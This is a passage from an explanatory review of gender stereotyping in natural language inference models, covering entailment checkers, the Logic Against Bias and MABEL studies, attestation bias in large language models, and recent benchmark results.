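Stereotyping would cause a different error. If a summary uses "he" for a surgeon who will explain the results on Monday, and the source doesn't give the surgeon's gender, the checker should not label the summary as entailed. In the test by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, BERT-base predicted entailment for 82.1% of pro-stereotypical pairs and 4.2% of anti-stereotypical ones. Suppose a summariser invents a person's gender 200 times, following the stereotype in half the cases, and a checker with these error rates passes only sentences it labels as entailed. It would pass about 82 of the 100 stereotyped cases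 and 4 of the other 100, so the stereotyped share of the invented genders would rise from half to about 95%. This calculation applies rates from edited photo captions to summaries, where the rates could be quite different.

Some researchers prefer not to use trained NLI models to check generated text. *AMR4NLI* (2023), which compares sentences using graphs of their meaning, notes that such checks often use measures that need no task-specific training, partly because these measures depend less on spurious cues.

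NLI models can also be used to detect bias in other models' output. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), researchers gave a language model questions that lacked enough information to identify a culprit, such as which of two people of different races had blown up a restaurant. They used the model's written reasoning as the premise, asked in the hypothesis whether one of the people could be identified as the answer, and counted entailment as bias. An NLI model that had learned stereotypes might predict entailment even when nothing in the reasoning identified a culprit. For questions that did contain the answer, the hypothesis always used the same words to ask whether the text stayed neutral and avoided generalisations. An NLI model that relied on the hypothesis alone would therefore give every text the same label.

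### Does training on entailment reduce stereotyping?

Evidence in *Logic Against Bias* (Luo and Glass, 2023) seems to contradict the earlier tests. Luo and Glass trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to classify MNLI pairs and found that these entailment models' outputs were less stereotyped than those of models trained to judge how similar two sentences are.

They attribute this to the training objective. Sentences about nurses and sentences about women often appear in similar contexts, so a model trained on similarity will place them close together. An entailment model is also trained on many pairs that are similar but neutral, so it has to learn that similarity isn't enough for entailment.

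Their occupation test uses 65 job titles and 142 gendered words, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Given "The person is a nurse", the model chooses between a sentence saying that the person is an uncle and one saying that the person is an aunt. If g is the percentage of choices that link an occupation to a man, the fairness score is

fairness = min(g, 100 − g) / 50

which is 100% when the choices are evenly split and 0 when they all go to one gender. A model that chose at random would also look fair, so Luo and Glass separately tested whether each model knew that an uncle is masculine and an aunt feminine.

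| Version of the model | BERT, gender recognised | BERT, fairness | RoBERTa, gender recognised | RoBERTa, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 64.1% | 91.3% | 57.0% | 72.7% |
| Supervised SimCSE (similarity) | 97.2% | 30.5% | 99.3% | 42.9% |
| Entailment model, using probabilities | 100% | 68.6% | 99.3% | 87.5% |
| Entailment model, using labels | 75.0% | 98.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |

The entailment models are much fairer than models trained with SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. But supervised SimCSE also uses NLI data, by making the representations of the two sentences in each entailment pair more similar. The comparison therefore suggests that the effect of NLI data on stereotyping depends on what a model learns to do with the data, and doesn't show that the data reduces stereotyping.

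The last two rows come from the same models. When Luo and Glass compared the probabilities of entailment, the BERT entailment model's fairness was 68.6%, lower than plain BERT's, although plain BERT was also poor at recognising gender. When they compared only the predicted labels, the entailment model's fairness rose to 98.4%. Two hypotheses can both be labelled neutral even if one has a higher probability of entailment, so comparing labels misses weak preferences. The 68.6% figure is the relevant one for a zero-shot classifier that ranks categories by probability.

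A pooled fairness score can also hide stereotypes that cancel out. A model that linked every nurse to a woman and every mechanic to a man would score 100% on a list with equal numbers of nurses and mechanics. Luo and Glass therefore used probabilities to compare the RoBERTa models occupation by occupation. The entailment model's combined score for fairness and gender recognition was more than 20 points higher than SimCSE's for most occupations, with "bartender" the one exception, so pooling does not fully explain the improvement.

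These results are compatible with the stereotyped inferences in the earlier occupation tests. "The person is an aunt" doesn't naturally restate "The person is a nurse", so neutral is an easy answer. "The nurse ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel" look like two captions for one photo, and a model trained on such captions is more likely to treat the nurse and the woman as the same person. Luo and Glass also used MNLI rather than SNLI. Their slogan that "logic leads to fairness" is too broad, since a model trained on entailment can stereotype less than one trained on similarity and still make many stereotyped inferences about captions.

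### Using entailment pairs to reduce stereotyping

*MABEL* uses NLI data deliberately to make BERT less stereotyped before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular task. The method starts with entailment pairs from SNLI and MNLI that contain a gendered word, and makes a copy of each with the gender words swapped in both sentences. It then trains BERT with three losses:

- A contrastive loss pulls the representation of each premise towards that of its own hypothesis and away from those of other hypotheses.
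- An alignment loss penalises any difference between the original pair and the swapped pair in how similar their two sentences are.
- A masked-word loss makes BERT keep predicting missing words, so that it doesn't lose its general knowledge of language.

The alignment loss for one pair is

[sim(p̂, ĥ) − sim(p, h)]²

where p and h are the representations of the original premise and hypothesis, p̂ and ĥ are those of the swapped versions, and sim is their cosine similarity (1 means they point in the same direction). Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for "A man is fixing a car" and "A man is repairing a vehicle", but 0.7 for the same sentences about a woman. The loss is 0.2², or 0.04, and training reduces it by making the two similarities more equal.

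MABEL can work even though SNLI contains stereotypes. If a caption about men has the hypothesis "Workers are outside", the gender-swapped copy pairs a caption about women with the same hypothesis. BERT is then trained on examples that pair "workers" equally often with both genders. Sharma and colleagues had mixed results when they only added swapped sentences to ordinary NLI training, but MABEL also penalises unequal treatment directly.

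The researchers fine-tuned MABEL on SNLI and gave it the occupation test by Dev and colleagues. It labelled a fraction of 0.977 of the pairs neutral, compared with 0.879 for ordinary BERT. It is unclear why Dev and colleagues' own BERT model scored only 0.397 on their test. The gap between the two BERT baselines is about five times as large as MABEL's improvement, so details of the fine-tuning or the choice of sentences may matter more than the method. MABEL's improvement over the baseline in the same experiment is still meaningful, but its score isn't comparable with the lower scores in other papers.

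The researchers also replaced the entailment pairs with other kinds of pairs.

| Pairs used in MABEL | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI entailment | 0.983 |
| SNLI entailment only | 0.973 |
| SNLI neutral | 0.945 |
| Paraphrased questions from the website Quora | 0.938 |
| MNLI entailment only | 0.927 |
| SNLI contradiction | 0.723 |

Neutral pairs and paraphrased questions worked nearly as well as entailment pairs, so the benefit doesn't depend on entailment alone. Contradiction pairs probably did badly because the contrastive loss pulled together sentences with conflicting meanings. Removing either the contrastive or the alignment loss lowered the score to between 0.88 and 0.89, about the same as ordinary BERT.

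MABEL also reduced gender bias on tasks other than NLI. In WinoBias, a test of whether a model links a pronoun to the right occupation, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 32.8 to 23.7 points for one type of sentence and from 12.5 to 3.4 for the other. When the model was fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from their biographies, the typical difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation fell only from 14.4 to 13.2 points. Average performance on a set of general language tasks hardly changed.

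### When a language model already rates the hypothesis as true

A large language model can give too much weight to the hypothesis even if it never learned an NLI dataset's label cues. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that models are more likely to predict entailment when they already rate the hypothesis as true. The researchers call this attestation bias because such statements are often attested in a model's training text.

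They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in three steps:

1. Show the model the hypothesis without a premise, and ask whether it is true, false or unknown.
2. Replace the relation in the original premise with a random one, keeping the same people, places or things. The hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" might now follow the premise "George Bush resided in Texas".
3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis, and compare the answers for hypotheses that the model did and did not rate as true.

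The answer in the third step should be no, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 predicted entailment.

| Test | Hypothesis rated true | Hypothesis not rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Original premise | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Random premise | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| Random premise, with an instruction to ignore whether statements are true | 39.0% | 17.6% |

With a random premise, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to predict entailment if it had rated the hypothesis as true, compared with 1.9 times for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore the truth of the statements made it slightly more cautious overall but left the ratio unchanged. McKenna and colleagues checked the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments, which could account for some of the apparent errors. These pairs could explain the whole gap only if they were heavily concentrated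 among the hypotheses rated as true.

A second experiment changed the names instead. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds if India is replaced with Helsinki and rice with Granny Smith apples. But when the researchers substituted other well-known names, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. This suggests that familiar facts had helped it with the original sentences.

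The result resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut because the model gives too much weight to the hypothesis and too little to the premise, but the source is different. A classifier trained on SNLI learns that "nobody" tends to appear in contradictions, whether or not the sentence is true. Attestation bias depends on the content of the hypothesis, and LLaMA and PaLM showed it after pretraining alone, so balancing the labels in an NLI dataset wouldn't remove it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) draws the same distinction and proposes asking a model about several factual variations of a pair and combining its answers.

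McKenna and colleagues describe how this could mislead someone who asks about a legal document or a company's rulebook. The model might confirm a rule it learned elsewhere, even though the document doesn't contain it. They present this as a possible harm and didn't measure it in a working system.

Attestation bias alone can't explain why a model links nurses with women and drivers with men, since it depends on the hypothesis, regardless of the occupation in the premise. But it could affect claims about groups. If a document describes a hospital without mentioning the sex of its staff, a model might wrongly classify the claim "Most nurses are women" as supported by the document because the claim is true in general.

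In the same experiments, models also predicted entailment more often when the hypothesis used more common wording than the premise. When names were replaced with placeholders such as "location X", this bias made false entailments 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely. "Man" and "woman" are both more common words than most job titles, so this bias, which is not a stereotype, might reduce neutral answers for both genders in the occupation tests.

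Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, though McKenna and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4 using a simpler test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 results are encouraging because current models did well on new pairs they couldn't have memorised. But a model that reasons well about new statements could still be misled by familiar ones.

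### Gender tests of current language models

Most of the recent tests for gender bias in language models don't use NLI. *Acmite* (2026) lists tests that compare the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences or ask questions about ambiguous situations. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) uses four sets of multiple-choice questions, and *GenderBench* (2025) has models choose job candidates and invent characters for stories. These tasks are closer than NLI to how people use chatbots, but they don't directly test whether a model treats a stereotype as following from a text.

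*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024) applied Dev and colleagues' test to two older families of models, OPT and Llama 2. It found that having a model first state the gender of each gendered word and occupation could reduce bias, but the benefit was limited by how well the model could classify those words.

Sun and colleagues provide the main NLI results for models from 2025 and 2026. Their simplest test covered only GPT-5.1, which inferred "the man" more often from male-typed occupations than from female-typed ones. They tested more models on a benchmark in which each pair combines three or all five of the cues that favour entailment.

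| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |

The design of the neutral pairs may explain much of the models' low scores with five cues, so the scores may be weaker evidence that the models are easily misled than they appear. In each neutral pair, the premise describes a person with a unisex name and a male-typed job, and the only reason to answer neutral is that the "he" of the hypothesis might not be that person. A model that took "he" to mean that person would answer entailment for every neutral pair. Because neutral pairs make up a third of the benchmark, the model would score 66.7% if it made no other mistakes, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 scored with reasoning.

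Reading "he" this way doesn't require a stereotype about the job. To find out whether the occupation matters, researchers would need matching pairs with female-typed jobs and with "she", and the five-cue benchmark has neither. The simpler test varies the occupation, but its published results cover only hypotheses about men and one version of GPT-5.1, dated November 2025.
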